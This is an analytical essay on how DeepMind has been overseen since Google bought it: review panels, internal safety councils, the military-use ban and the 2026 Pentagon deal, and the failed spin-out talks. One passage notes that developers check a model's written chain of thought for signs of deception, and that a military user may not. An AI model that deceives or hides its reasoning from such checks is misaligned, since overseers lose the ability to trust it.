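The reviewers' first report came out in July 2017, just after Britain's Information Commissioner found that the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, had broken data protection law when it gave DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients to test the Streams app. The reviewers had already commissioned their own legal opinion, which matched the commissioner's view that DeepMind had only processed the data on behalf of the Royal Free and that the Royal Free remained legally in charge of it. They had also paid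 for a security audit, which found minor weaknesses.

Quartz reported in *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren’t clear how it uses health data* that the reviewers seemed unsure how the company applied AI to medical records, even though they had special access to its staff and technical systems. Streams used no AI and displayed alerts from a standard NHS formula, while DeepMind trained AI on eye scans and X-rays in separate research projects.

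The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel's *Annual Report* (2018) examined the relationship with Google further. The panel asked whether Alphabet could order DeepMind Health to abandon several ethical positions it had taken that the law did not require, and how much a new chief executive could change. It recommended that DeepMind Health entrench its separation from its parent and find ways to make its public commitments reliable even where they were not legally binding.

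The reviewers also examined a promise on DeepMind Health's website that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". The company's breast-cancer research project was going to use a Google cloud service, and the reviewers warned that some people might think it was already breaking that promise. They did not think so themselves, and noted that many large companies chose Google's cloud because it was secure. They asked DeepMind Health to explain in simple language what the promise meant.

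The company replied the same month in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018). The unit's head stressed that its contracts allowed it to use patient data only on the hospitals' instructions, and he promised to make those contracts clearer to the public. His list of next steps included no plan to protect the commitments that were not in a contract, which was the gap the reviewers had identified.

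That November, DeepMind's founders announced that Google would take over the lab's health division. MIT Technology Review noted that DeepMind had repeatedly promised never to share data with Google, and thought the lab was weakening that commitment. A spokesperson replied that the contracts were still in force and that hospitals still controlled their patients' data. Nothing in this record shows that Google misused the data. The hospitals kept their enforceable contracts, but the separation from Google that DeepMind had advertised to patients ended, and the review panel closed.

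No one on the panel could stop DeepMind's owner from moving the health unit or ending the review. A representative of DeepMind Health and the panel's chair together nominated new reviewers, but DeepMind's head of applied AI had the final say. In 2018 the reviewers also agreed to accept £6,157 a year each, because the growing workload made unpaid service unsustainable, and to give the company five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. These terms were reasonable for a working committee, but they didn't give the panel power over the owner's decisions.

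### Google's external council

Google's own attempt at outside oversight was much shorter-lived. On 26 March 2019 Kent Walker, its chief legal officer, announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019) reported that philosophers, engineers and policy experts would review Google's AI projects. The council's eight members were to meet four times that year. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) described military work and the use of AI by authoritarian governments as possible subjects.

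Google employees petitioned the company to remove Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, from the council over her positions on immigrants and gay and transgender people. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, turned down his place within days, as AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google's AI Ethics Panel* (2019) reported. Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met. It explained the decision in an editor's note at the top of its original blog post, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), saying that the council could not work as Google had wanted "in the current environment" and that Google would find other ways to get outside opinions.

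The council ended before anyone could see whether Google would take its advice. It failed mainly over appointments. Google had chosen the members itself, so Google's employees blamed the company for a choice they disliked, and the company could remove the problem by cancelling the council. A more independent body might have chosen equally controversial people, but Google could not have dissolved it so easily.

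### Whether outsiders serve their own reputations

Sergey Brin, Google's other co-founder, reportedly objected to outside overseers because he thought they would serve their own reputations. This worry is reasonable. An academic who joins an ethics board may gain more admiration from denouncing a harmless project than from quietly improving a risky one. If the company becomes unpopular, they also have a reason to resign just when the board most needs a sensible member. Acquisti's withdrawal fits part of this pattern, though he may equally have thought the council was a poor way to do the job.

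The health panel's reports are a better test for grandstanding because its members could publish what they liked. They could easily have made a scandal of a broken promise to patients in the breast-cancer project, but they asked for clearer wording instead. Their lawyer agreed with the regulator that the hospitals were responsible for the data. After the company dealt with the weaknesses found in the first security audit, the panel decided that a second was unnecessary. Its members also wrote that they did not believe DeepMind Health had a hidden profit motive, when the Cambridge Analytica scandal had made it fashionable to distrust technology companies.

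Much of the panel's criticism concerned mundane matters. It complained that DeepMind Health reimbursed patient advisers with shopping vouchers instead of cash, which disadvantaged the poorest. It also asked for more user testing in worst-case scenarios and warned that hospital staff might start to ignore alerts if the app sent too many. The company accepted several of these points. It had also begun publishing new hospital contracts on its website, as the panel had recommended the year before.

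Reviewers who care about their reputations also have a reason to be careful, since an expert who misses a scandal may look foolish. Suleyman seems to have relied on this when he chose well-known reviewers and paid them nothing.

The reports do less to dispel the opposite suspicion, that outsiders grow too friendly with the company. The 2018 report opened by calling DeepMind Health's decision to create the panel "very unusual and brave". Readers cannot tell what the panel chose to leave out of its reports. The panel also reviewed hospital software, in which Google had relatively little at stake. A board with a veto over Google's most valuable models would face far more pressure from both sides.

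The SpaceX meeting is better evidence for Brin's distrust of outsiders than the health panel, but the problem at that meeting was mostly competing business interests. A rule barring board members from founding or financing a rival for several years would address that. Excluding all outsiders would too, but it would leave the company to judge itself.

### The councils that exist now

DeepMind's current review bodies are internal. Google DeepMind's own account in March 2026, *Responsibility & Safety*, describes two. Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, chair the Responsibility and Safety Council, which checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams involved. Shane Legg leads the AGI Safety Council, which works with that council on extreme risks from powerful future systems. The account names no outside members.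 It also does not mention the 2014 agreement or the Advanced Technology Review Council, so it is unclear whether either is still active.

The table applies the four properties to these councils and to the earlier bodies.

| Body | Who appoints it? | What does it see? | Can it veto? | Does it report in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI board in the 2014 agreement, as 1843 described it | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, but only over AGI | No |
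| Health panel, 2016–18 | Weak: DeepMind had the final say | Strong: broad access to staff and systems | No | Yes, every year |
| Google's external council, 2019 | Weak: Google chose the members | Nothing, as it never met | No | It never met |
| Advanced Technology Review Council, as of 2021 | Weak: mostly Google executives | New projects and products | Unknown | No known reports |
| Responsibility and Safety Council, 2026 | Weak: lab executives chair it | Research, projects and collaborations | Advises; no stated veto | No known reports |
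| AGI Safety Council, 2026 | Weak: a co-founder leads it | Work bearing on extreme risks | No stated veto | No known reports |

The current councils probably do best on access. Executives who work in the lab every day can learn about a project long before an outside board would, and they understand the technology. They may also be able to stop a project. Ibrahim, for example, has authority as chief operating officer that no outside reviewer had. But she is an employee, and her superiors at Google can overrule her.

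The councils are therefore only as independent of Google as the lab is, and the lab's independence appears to be shrinking. In Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), three DeepMind engineers said that Hassabis's departure as chief executive was moving power from London to Google's headquarters in California. One called it a "small step" in a continuing trend. Google's spokesperson said that Hassabis was taking on an expanded role in science and long-term strategy. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Google is also under pressure to release better models as it struggles to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. An internal reviewer who wants to delay a model must now persuade colleagues who are trying to catch up. The Responsibility and Safety Council must also judge projects by principles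 that Google wrote and can change.

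## DeepMind's ban on military and surveillance use

DeepMind's founders also wanted Google to prohibit military and surveillance uses of their technology. A ban specifies forbidden uses in advance, so nobody has to appoint an oversight board, teach its members about the technology or wait for their verdict on each project. Employees who see a new contract can check it against the ban themselves.

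To work, the ban has to define its terms. Taken literally, a ban on military purposes would stop an army dentist from using an AI model to book check-ups. A ban on weapons would allow that, but it might also allow a model that picks out buildings in drone footage for other people to bomb. Unless the contract names someone else, the owner will settle such cases. Somebody also has to find out what the customer does with the technology, which is difficult when the customer is an intelligence agency.

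### What Google promised in 2014

The best evidence of the promise comes from Hassabis, one of the sellers, who said the acquisition agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026, recalls this statement in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. The Executive Functions interview also described a ban on military use as a condition of the sale.

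The clause is secret, like the rest of the contract, and accounts differ on what it bans. Hassabis spoke of military and intelligence purposes. Turner's essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes a ban on "military or weapons purposes", and Time magazine has written of military and surveillance uses. These terms cover different activities. For example, a police force that runs face recognition on shoppers is carrying out surveillance, but few people would call it intelligence work.

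The phrase "technology coming out of DeepMind" is just as vague. The lab has published much of its research, and Google cannot stop a foreign army from reading it, so the clause presumably covered only what Google used or supplied. Outsiders do not know whether it covered a Google product with a small DeepMind component, whether it had an end date, or who could waive it.

### Google's own rules, 2018 to 2025

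Google adopted a company-wide restriction only in 2018, after thousands of employees signed a letter protesting its supply of AI to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Google decided not to renew the Maven contract and published its AI Principles, which ruled out weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Turner credits the principles with leading Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract that year.

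In 2018, DeepMind and its three founders also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised the pledge, which describes these as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed it too.

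Google's principles covered the whole company, but they forbade much less than the 2014 promise as Hassabis described it. Because they were only a policy, Google could also rewrite them without anyone else's consent.

Well before Google rewrote its rules, some staff thought it was breaking them. Their main complaint was Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with Israel. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, writes that Nimbus supplies Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers with advanced AI tools. According to HR NEWS, in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, Google fired US employees who protested against the contract in 2024 and rejects the premise that its technology is being used to harm civilians. In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter urging Google to drop its military contracts, as Time reported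 that August. If any of the tools in Nimbus came from DeepMind and reached the Israeli military, Google may have broken the 2014 promise years before it signed with the Pentagon.

On 4 February 2025, Google announced new AI Principles without the bans on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. Google now apparently asks whether "the benefits substantially outweigh the harms". Turner says this is not a principle at all, because people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. He is right that this was a large change. The old rule excluded some projects from the start, but now someone chosen by Google has to judge every project.

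Hassabis has since said that "nothing's changed about our principles". The list of forbidden uses had changed, though he may have meant that Google's values or its care in reviewing projects had not. Turner pointed out the change to colleagues in an internal message before he left. According to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*, which relays a Business Insider report, Turner asked how he could rely on the careful oversight Hassabis described if he could not trust a statement so easy to check.

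### The 2026 agreement with the Pentagon

In January 2026, the US Department of Defense, which President Trump has renamed the Department of War, gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic challenged the label in court, where a judge called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Turner. OpenAI signed a deal that it said protected the same limits Anthropic had insisted on, though some analysts found wide loopholes in it.

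Google signed a deal with the Pentagon on 27 April. A Pentagon official confirmed that it covered classified work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Google said it had amended an existing contract and would provide access through an API, a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to a model. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists them as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX.

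The public knows the wording of Google's deal with the Pentagon only through The Information. The site reported that the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose" and that the full details are classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post quotes more of the text. Both sides agree that the AI is not meant for, and "should not" be used for, "domestic mass surveillance" or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". But Google gets no "right to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Reuters said it could not confirm the report.

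If the report is accurate, the limits are weak. Contracts usually impose a duty with "shall not", whereas "should not" reads more like advice. The quoted text doesn't explain what counts as appropriate oversight, and "domestic" excludes people abroad. In Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Turner calls the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". He posted that Google had also committed to modify its safety filters at the government's request. Google told reporters that it remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

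The table shows how each commitment, read plainly, applies to four possible uses. It has no column for the 2025 principles because they no longer explicitly rule out weapons or surveillance.

| Possible use | 2014 promise, in Hassabis's words | Google's 2018 principles | 2018 weapons pledge | 2026 contract, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling repairs to army lorries | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
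| Searching foreigners' phone calls for a spy agency | Forbidden | Depends on "internationally accepted norms" | Allowed | Allowed if lawful |
| Suggesting bombing targets for an officer to approve | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed if lawful |
| Choosing and attacking targets with no human involved | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | "Should not", but Google has no veto |

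Even a strict ban would be hard to check on a classified network. Turner guesses that the military runs Gemini on its own servers with no connection to Google, in which case Google cannot see what anyone asks the model to do. Developers also look for signs of deception in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and Turner doubts that the military will have people trained to read it. If Google had kept the 2014 promise in its broad form, it would have avoided both problems by keeping DeepMind's models off military networks.

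### Turner's attempt to stop the deal

In January 2026, after federal agents shot two people dead, Turner began trying to get Google to stop selling cloud services to US immigration agencies. By late February he was mainly trying to prevent a Pentagon deal. Senior managers told him that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not sign an "all lawful use" contract. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought they would sign one, citing Google's government business and its exposure to antitrust cases, but he does not think it persuaded anyone.

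His plan depended on how much losing staff would hurt Google. He reckoned that the company would not care if 100 research engineers quit, but that it could hardly do without Dean, who co-led the Gemini project. He also preferred to rely on one person because Google could break up a group by offering a few of its members large retention bonuses. About 250 colleagues signed his petition asking Dean to fight for them. Dean then publicly broke with Google's silence by signing a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.

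Turner also wrote a 25-page counteroffer that Google could have put to the Pentagon. It included contract terms requiring human control of targeting and forbidding untargeted profiling, and a seven-member review body chosen by the chief scientist. The body could only advise, and could delay a contract by at most ten days. But if Google overruled it, all the company's AI employees would learn of it in a yearly report, and Google would have to give notice before dissolving the body. These powers were modest, but they would have made it harder for Google to let the body disappear quietly, as the board promised in 2014 seems to have done.

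Turner suggested over lunch on 17 March that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis on 1 April, and Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Members of their teams seemed enthusiastic but said a reply would take months. Google signed the deal less than four weeks after Turner's message to Hassabis. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. and says Google never announced it internally. He left on 9 June without another job.

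A Google spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had been receptive to Turner's ideas, Antena 3 reported, which doesn't contradict his account of what happened to the proposal. His account is one man's view of a dispute he lost, and parts of it are guesses. He infers from the lack of binding limits in the contract that Dean never threatened to resign, but Dean could have made the threat and failed to secure them. When Dean left in August to start his own company, Turner credited him with honouring the 2018 pledge, while acknowledging that no public information connected Dean's departure to the deal.

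Other employees protested more openly. More than 600, out of a workforce of nearly 195,000, signed a letter in April asking Google to refuse classified work. Paul (2026) reported in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* that DeepMind workers sought union recognition in May. They wanted Google to restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. The first two demands closely resemble what DeepMind's founders asked for in 2014.

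René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android, resigned in June. Two more researchers left DeepMind in October. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, told the BBC that Google's oversight was "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified settings, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. The other, Sofia Liguori, had worked on routing power through electrical grids. After the deal, she stopped working for a while by combining sick leave and holiday, and she later said staff should have gone on strike. Google replied that it follows a consistent process for such contracts, including compliance with its AI principles, and that employees can raise concerns safely.

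Protest had worked much better in 2018, when Google gave up Maven. By 2026, Google's main competitors had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had shown with Anthropic what it might do to a company that refused. Google probably thought losing some researchers would do it less harm than refusing.

### Did Google break the promise?

The case that Google broke its promise rests on Hassabis's statement that no technology from DeepMind would serve military or intelligence purposes. Google DeepMind builds Gemini, and Google has agreed to supply its AI for classified military work. Hassabis's wording makes no exception for lawful uses or for uses that a human supervises. Confirming a breach of contract would require reading the 2014 clause to see whether it was as broad and lasting as he made it sound.

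Google could answer that the promise lapsed in 2023, when DeepMind merged with Google Brain. The founders sold Google their own company's technology and had no claim over what Google's other researchers invented. Gemini combines the work of both groups. If the promise covers everything that contains DeepMind's ideas, a lab that cost a few hundred million pounds can keep Google's most important product out of the defence market indefinitely, and Google is unlikely to have knowingly agreed to that.

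This is a reasonable argument about what the two sides intended, but accepting it would make such promises nearly worthless, since any buyer could escape one by merging two teams. Gemini also comes from a unit that still has DeepMind in its name, and Hassabis was running that unit when Google signed. The answer depends on how the 2014 agreement defines DeepMind's technology and whether it mentions reorganisations. Any agreement that moved the lab's intellectual property into the merged unit might also help settle the question.

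The best defence of Google is that it was right to change the promise. In 2014, DeepMind was known for a program that played old Atari games. Twelve years later, AI matters to national defence, and authoritarian governments will use it whether or not DeepMind approves. Hassabis has argued that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. Another argument is that voters have some control over their government but none over DeepMind's founders. Value the Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* reported that Google's Kent Walker told staff in a memo that the company had "proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days".

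Even the clause denying Google a veto has a sensible purpose. A military cannot plan around software that its supplier might withdraw during a war, and The New York Times reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018. Google still refuses some military work. Turner acknowledges that it stopped bidding for a drone contract and that its ethics review apparently has "teeth that bite, at least sometimes".

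Turner replies that even someone who accepts all this could allow the military some uses and refuse others. National security is a good reason to help with missile defence, but a poor one for leaving out a binding ban on domestic mass surveillance. Google also signed two months after the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, which suggests that it gave in to pressure. And even if a company has good reasons for changing a promise, it is still bound by that promise unless the other side agrees to the change. Hassabis's name on the 2025 announcement suggests that he accepted the change to Google's policy, but he was only one of the sellers, and by then he had worked for Google for eleven years.

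On the public evidence, Google is no longer keeping the promise that Hassabis described. The 2014 agreement and any later amendments would largely settle whether Google also breached its contract. If the sellers signed a waiver before the Pentagon deal, the parties had revised the promise. If the agreement defines the covered technology as only what DeepMind built before the merger, that would support the view that the promise had lapsed, at least for newer models. If there is no such waiver or definition, and the ban is as broad as Hassabis said, Google breached the agreement.

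## DeepMind's attempt to become a separate company, 2015 to 2021

Even if an AI lab has an oversight board, the company that owns the lab can reorganise it around the board. To try to solve this problem, DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google from 2015 to 2021 over a spin-out that would make DeepMind a separate legal entity with its own directors. The effort was called Project Mario.

### What a separate company adds

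A company's directors have more power than an oversight board, which can at most forbid things. They can also approve a budget, appoint a chief executive and sue another company. Independent directors of a separate DeepMind could decline to sell Google a model for a use the lab opposed, whereas an oversight board would have to object to something Google was already entitled to do.

Separation would also make contracts between the two companies easier to enforce, because directors whom Google could not dismiss might reject an amendment or sue. DeepMind would employ its own researchers, so Google could not move them to another team, though it could still offer them more money to leave.

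Funding is the hardest part to separate. A parent that pays a lab's bills one year at a time can get its way by threatening not to pay the next year's, even if the lab's constitution puts someone else in charge. A lab that wants real independence needs a commitment of several years that covers computing power as well as cash.

A separate company without these protections is easy to get. Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs in the same year it ended the talks over DeepMind's independence, so it evidently did not object to separate companies that it controlled.

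### How good the evidence is

Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, which the magazine Colossus excerpted in March 2026, describes the negotiations in detail. Mallaby interviewed other people too, but he spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, so his account leans towards DeepMind's side. Hassabis spent years asking for independence and may well remember Google's encouraging remarks better than its reservations.

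Parmy Olson's May 2021 report in the Wall Street Journal is a useful check on the book because it came out almost five years earlier. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) relays her main findings. The founders had suggested giving DeepMind the legal structure of a non-profit because they thought powerful AI "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity". Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021) adds that DeepMind's leaders had proposed a partial spin-out.

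The Journal's report supports the outline of Mallaby's story, including the length of the talks and the non-profit structure. The figures below for board seats and money come from Mallaby. Neither company has published the draft agreements.

### A board with nine seats

One design gave DeepMind, Alphabet and independent directors three seats each on the new company's board. If decisions required a simple majority of five votes, DeepMind and Alphabet would each need the support of two independent directors to outvote the other and control AGI.

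This design would have protected DeepMind from Alphabet better than it protected the public from the two of them together. The independents had an equal share of the seats, but they would have decided the outcome only when DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed. If both wanted to release a model quickly, perhaps because a competitor was about to release one, their six votes would have been enough to overrule the three independents.

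A higher threshold would fix this. If releasing an AGI required seven of the nine votes, any group of three could stop it. But if the same threshold applied to ordinary business, Alphabet's directors could block the budget until they got what they wanted. The founders would have needed a separate rule for dangerous decisions and a definition of which decisions were dangerous. Writing that definition is much the same problem as defining AGI in the 2014 agreement.

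How the independent directors were replaced would matter just as much. If all nine directors elected each successor, those from DeepMind and Alphabet could settle on someone acceptable to both, and after a few retirements every independent might owe their seat to them. If the remaining independents chose the successors, they would stay independent of both companies but would answer to nobody.

Control of the board would not have determined who controlled the money or the technology. Alphabet could have kept three seats and still decided how much to pay each year. DeepMind's intellectual property would have had to be formally transferred to the new company, and Google would have wanted a licence to keep using it. A broad enough licence would have let Google build products from DeepMind's research without asking the board.

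### The 2016 term sheet and the company without shares

The talks produced a term sheet in 2016. A term sheet summarises what two sides expect to agree and usually binds neither until they sign full contracts. This one would have encouraged the founders, since it meant Google had considered a separation seriously enough to put terms in writing. But without full contracts, the pre-sale agreement that 9to5Google described still determined who controlled AGI and the intellectual property, and Google still funded DeepMind.

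The founders also proposed making DeepMind a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that non-profits commonly use. This is probably the non-profit structure in Olson's report. Such a company has members instead of shareholders, and each member promises to pay a small sum, often £1, if the company fails. Because it has no shares, nobody can buy control of it on the stock market.

The form would have changed the directors' legal duties. Directors of an ordinary British company must promote its success for the benefit of its members. Under the Companies Act 2006, if a company's purposes go beyond benefiting its members, directors must pursue those purposes instead. If DeepMind's constitution had made developing AI safely for everyone its purpose, its directors could have turned down a profitable contract without worrying that they were failing investors.

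The members would still have had great power. In Britain, a simple majority of members' votes can remove a director, and three-quarters can normally rewrite the constitution. If Alphabet were the only member, it could do both, and the new legal form would not protect DeepMind's independence. If DeepMind, Alphabet and a group of outsiders each held a third of the votes, any one of them could block a change to the constitution, and any two could replace the directors. The founders' design would therefore have depended heavily on who the members were, which can't be determined from a description of the board.

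A company without shares also has trouble raising money, because investors who want a return cannot buy part of it. It has to find donors, borrow, sell services or create a subsidiary with shares, whose investors would then want influence of their own. This is manageable for a charity that runs a museum, but harder for DeepMind, which needed hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

### Pichai's plan to divide the lab

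In 2017, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, proposed splitting DeepMind's research from its applied work. A split could have given each side the part it valued more. Google's commercial interest was strongest in the applied work, which by then included reducing the energy use of its data centres, while the founders cared most about who would control the advanced systems that might come out of the research.

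But a general AI system would fall on both sides of that line, because researchers would build it and it would be useful for nearly everything Google sells. Unless the contract specified who controlled a research system once it became useful, Google could have claimed an AGI as an application while DeepMind claimed it as research. The applied teams depended on the researchers' inventions, so intellectual property would have had to cross the line constantly. A research company with no products would have earned little, so Google would still have controlled its funding.

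The plan would also have separated the founders. Giles Turner and Mark Bergen (2019) reported in *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* that Suleyman ran the applied division. Hassabis's reputation rested on research. If the applied division went to Google, Suleyman would either go with it or lose his job, and the founders could no longer threaten to take the whole lab away. This would have helped Pichai, though he may not have intended it.

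Google has since taken the opposite approach, bringing research and products together and then putting both under Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai. According to Pichai's August 2026 message to staff, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Kavukcuoglu now oversees frontier research, the development of Gemini, and the Gemini app.

### $15 billion over ten years

A second term sheet, in 2018, offered DeepMind the most. Google would have provided $15 billion over ten years. The main weakness of a separate board was that Google could cut the budget whenever it disliked the directors' decisions, and the agreement would have prevented this if it made the payments unconditional.

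The sum was generous for the time, at an average of $1.5 billion a year. DeepMind lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019, according to The Verge, so one year's money would have covered that loss more than twice over.

The lab would have spent much of the money on computing, though, and Google was the obvious supplier. A cloud company that owes a lab $1.5 billion a year can recover part of it by charging the lab high prices, or it can give other customers new chips first. To be worth its face value, the contract would also have had to guarantee an amount of computing, or at least a price. Those terms would have been hard to set in 2018, because nobody could have said what kind of chips a lab would need in 2028.

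The money would also have run out sooner than expected. OpenAI was projecting losses of $14 billion for 2026, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*. At that rate, $15 billion would last about thirteen months. A research lab could spend less because it wouldn't have to serve OpenAI's many chatbot users, but if DeepMind wanted to train the most advanced models, it would still have had to ask Google for more money years before the ten years were up. Google could then have asked for control in return, much as the owner of Hart's coal mine could demand a high price for cleaner coal.

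The table compares the designs with the agreement already in force. Because the drafts are unpublished, some entries describe what each structure would normally produce.

| Arrangement | Control of AGI | Control of the money | Control of the intellectual property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before the 2014 sale, as 1843 described it | An ethics board | Google | Google could not take it unilaterally |
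| Nine-seat board | Any five directors, so neither side alone | Alphabet, unless it committed funds in advance | The new company, subject to Google's licence |
| 2016 term sheet | No change before full contracts | Google | No change before full contracts |
| Company limited by guarantee | Directors with a duty to the stated purpose; members could replace them | Whoever gave or lent it money | The new company |
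| Pichai's split, 2017 | Disputed, unless the contract said where AGI belonged | Google | Divided between research and applied work |
| 2018 term sheet | The new company's board, once full contracts existed | Google would owe $15 billion over ten years | The new company, probably with a licence for Google |

### The plan to walk away

To put pressure on Google, DeepMind's founders planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors so that they could leave if the talks failed. Hassabis and Suleyman recruited Reid Hoffman to pledge the first $1 billion, and lawyers and bankers spent three years trying to persuade Google to let the lab go, as Axios reported from Mallaby's book.

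Hoffman was a surprising choice, since he had attended the safety board's meeting at SpaceX and then backed OpenAI, DeepMind's rival. Hassabis went back to him for money anyway, which suggests that few people were both able to finance an AI lab and sympathetic to its founders' worries about corporate control. Hoffman's funding would also have given him a large role in DeepMind's future.

At DeepMind's 2019 rate of loss, $1 billion would have paid for about eighteen months and $5 billion for seven and a half years. The $1 billion alone equaled Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, made in 2019. But the other $4 billion was still only planned, and investors would have had to accept either a company without shares or a legal form other than the one the founders wanted.

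The founders could have used the money in two ways. They could have offered to buy DeepMind back, which would have kept the lab intact with its models and code but required Google's consent. Or they could have resigned, started a new company and invited their colleagues to join. That would not have required Google's consent, but the new company would have started with no technology.

The legal ties from the 2014 sale made the second option difficult. Google owned DeepMind, including its code, patents, trained models and data. No published account of the pre-sale agreement includes a right for the founders to take that property elsewhere. Researchers who rebuilt their old systems from memory would have risked a lawsuit over trade secrets. Any non-compete clause in their contracts would have delayed them further, and they would have lost any Google shares that had not yet vested.

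The threat would work only if Google believed that the founders would accept these consequences and that most of the important researchers would follow them. Some surely would have. Others had joined DeepMind because it had a rich parent and nearly unlimited computing power, which was why the founders had sold the company. A researcher halfway through a project that needed Google's computers had good reason to stay and finish it.

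The threat would still have worried Google, because losing even half of DeepMind to a new competitor would have been a disaster for its AI research. That may well explain why Google kept negotiating and why the 2018 terms were so generous. But Google lost very little by continuing to talk. Until a contract was signed, it stayed in control of DeepMind, and its other engineers had more time to learn DeepMind's methods. Google could have benefited from the delay without planning it.

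Researchers later left one at a time. In a single week in June 2026, John Jumper, who co-invented AlphaFold, went to Anthropic and the Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026). Two more AlphaFold veterans followed Jumper. By then rival labs had plenty of money to hire them, so leaving was much easier for an individual than in 2018. But people who leave separately for different companies cannot bargain over how their former lab is governed.

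### Why Google's position hardened

Google told DeepMind that non-profit status made no sense after all the money Google had put in, according to The Verge. Google also had a stronger reason to object than the money already spent. It had borne years of losses in the hope of a return, and DeepMind was asking it to give up most of that return just as it came into view. Under the nine-seat design, Google would have had only three of the nine votes on what to do with an AGI it had paid for, which any chief executive would have had difficulty explaining to shareholders.

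DeepMind could have met part of the objection by granting Google an exclusive licence to use everything short of AGI commercially, in return for the $15 billion. Google would then have received the products that existing research made possible. But it would have lost its residual control rights, which let it decide what DeepMind researched next, move DeepMind's best people onto an urgent project, or merge the lab with another team.

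In 2015, such rights over DeepMind were not worth much to Google, because the lab mostly published papers and built programs that played games. Its later work on data centres and Android batteries brought uncertain financial benefits. But Google's executives repeatedly said that the company's future lay in AI. As that became more plausible, the right to direct DeepMind became more valuable, and Google would have wanted more money to give it up. When control of a lab is worth more to a buyer than keeping its promise of independence, the buyer has reason to break that promise and to refuse to sign another.

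DeepMind's rising losses, like its potential, gave Google a reason to keep control. A company can fund a cheap laboratory as a gift to science, but a laboratory that loses nearly half a billion pounds in a year needs a commercial justification. The founders would have done best to get the full contracts signed early, when Google thought of the lab as an interesting research project.

Two years after the talks ended, Google used its control of DeepMind to merge it with Google Brain. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as an attempt to keep from falling behind in the AI race. If DeepMind had been a separate company with nine directors, Alphabet would have needed at least two votes from outside its own group to approve the merger. It might have got them, since Hassabis took charge of the combined lab, but DeepMind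 could have asked for something in exchange.

### The end of the talks

DeepMind lost its most prominent negotiator before the talks finished. Turner and Bergen reported that Suleyman went on leave in August 2019 after controversy over some of the projects he had led. A DeepMind spokeswoman said he was taking time out "after 10 hectic years". He later took a job at Google. In December 2019, Pichai, already chief executive of Google, also became chief executive of Alphabet, replacing Larry Page, who had bought DeepMind. The founders now had to win independence from an Alphabet chief executive who also ran the business that most wanted to use their work.

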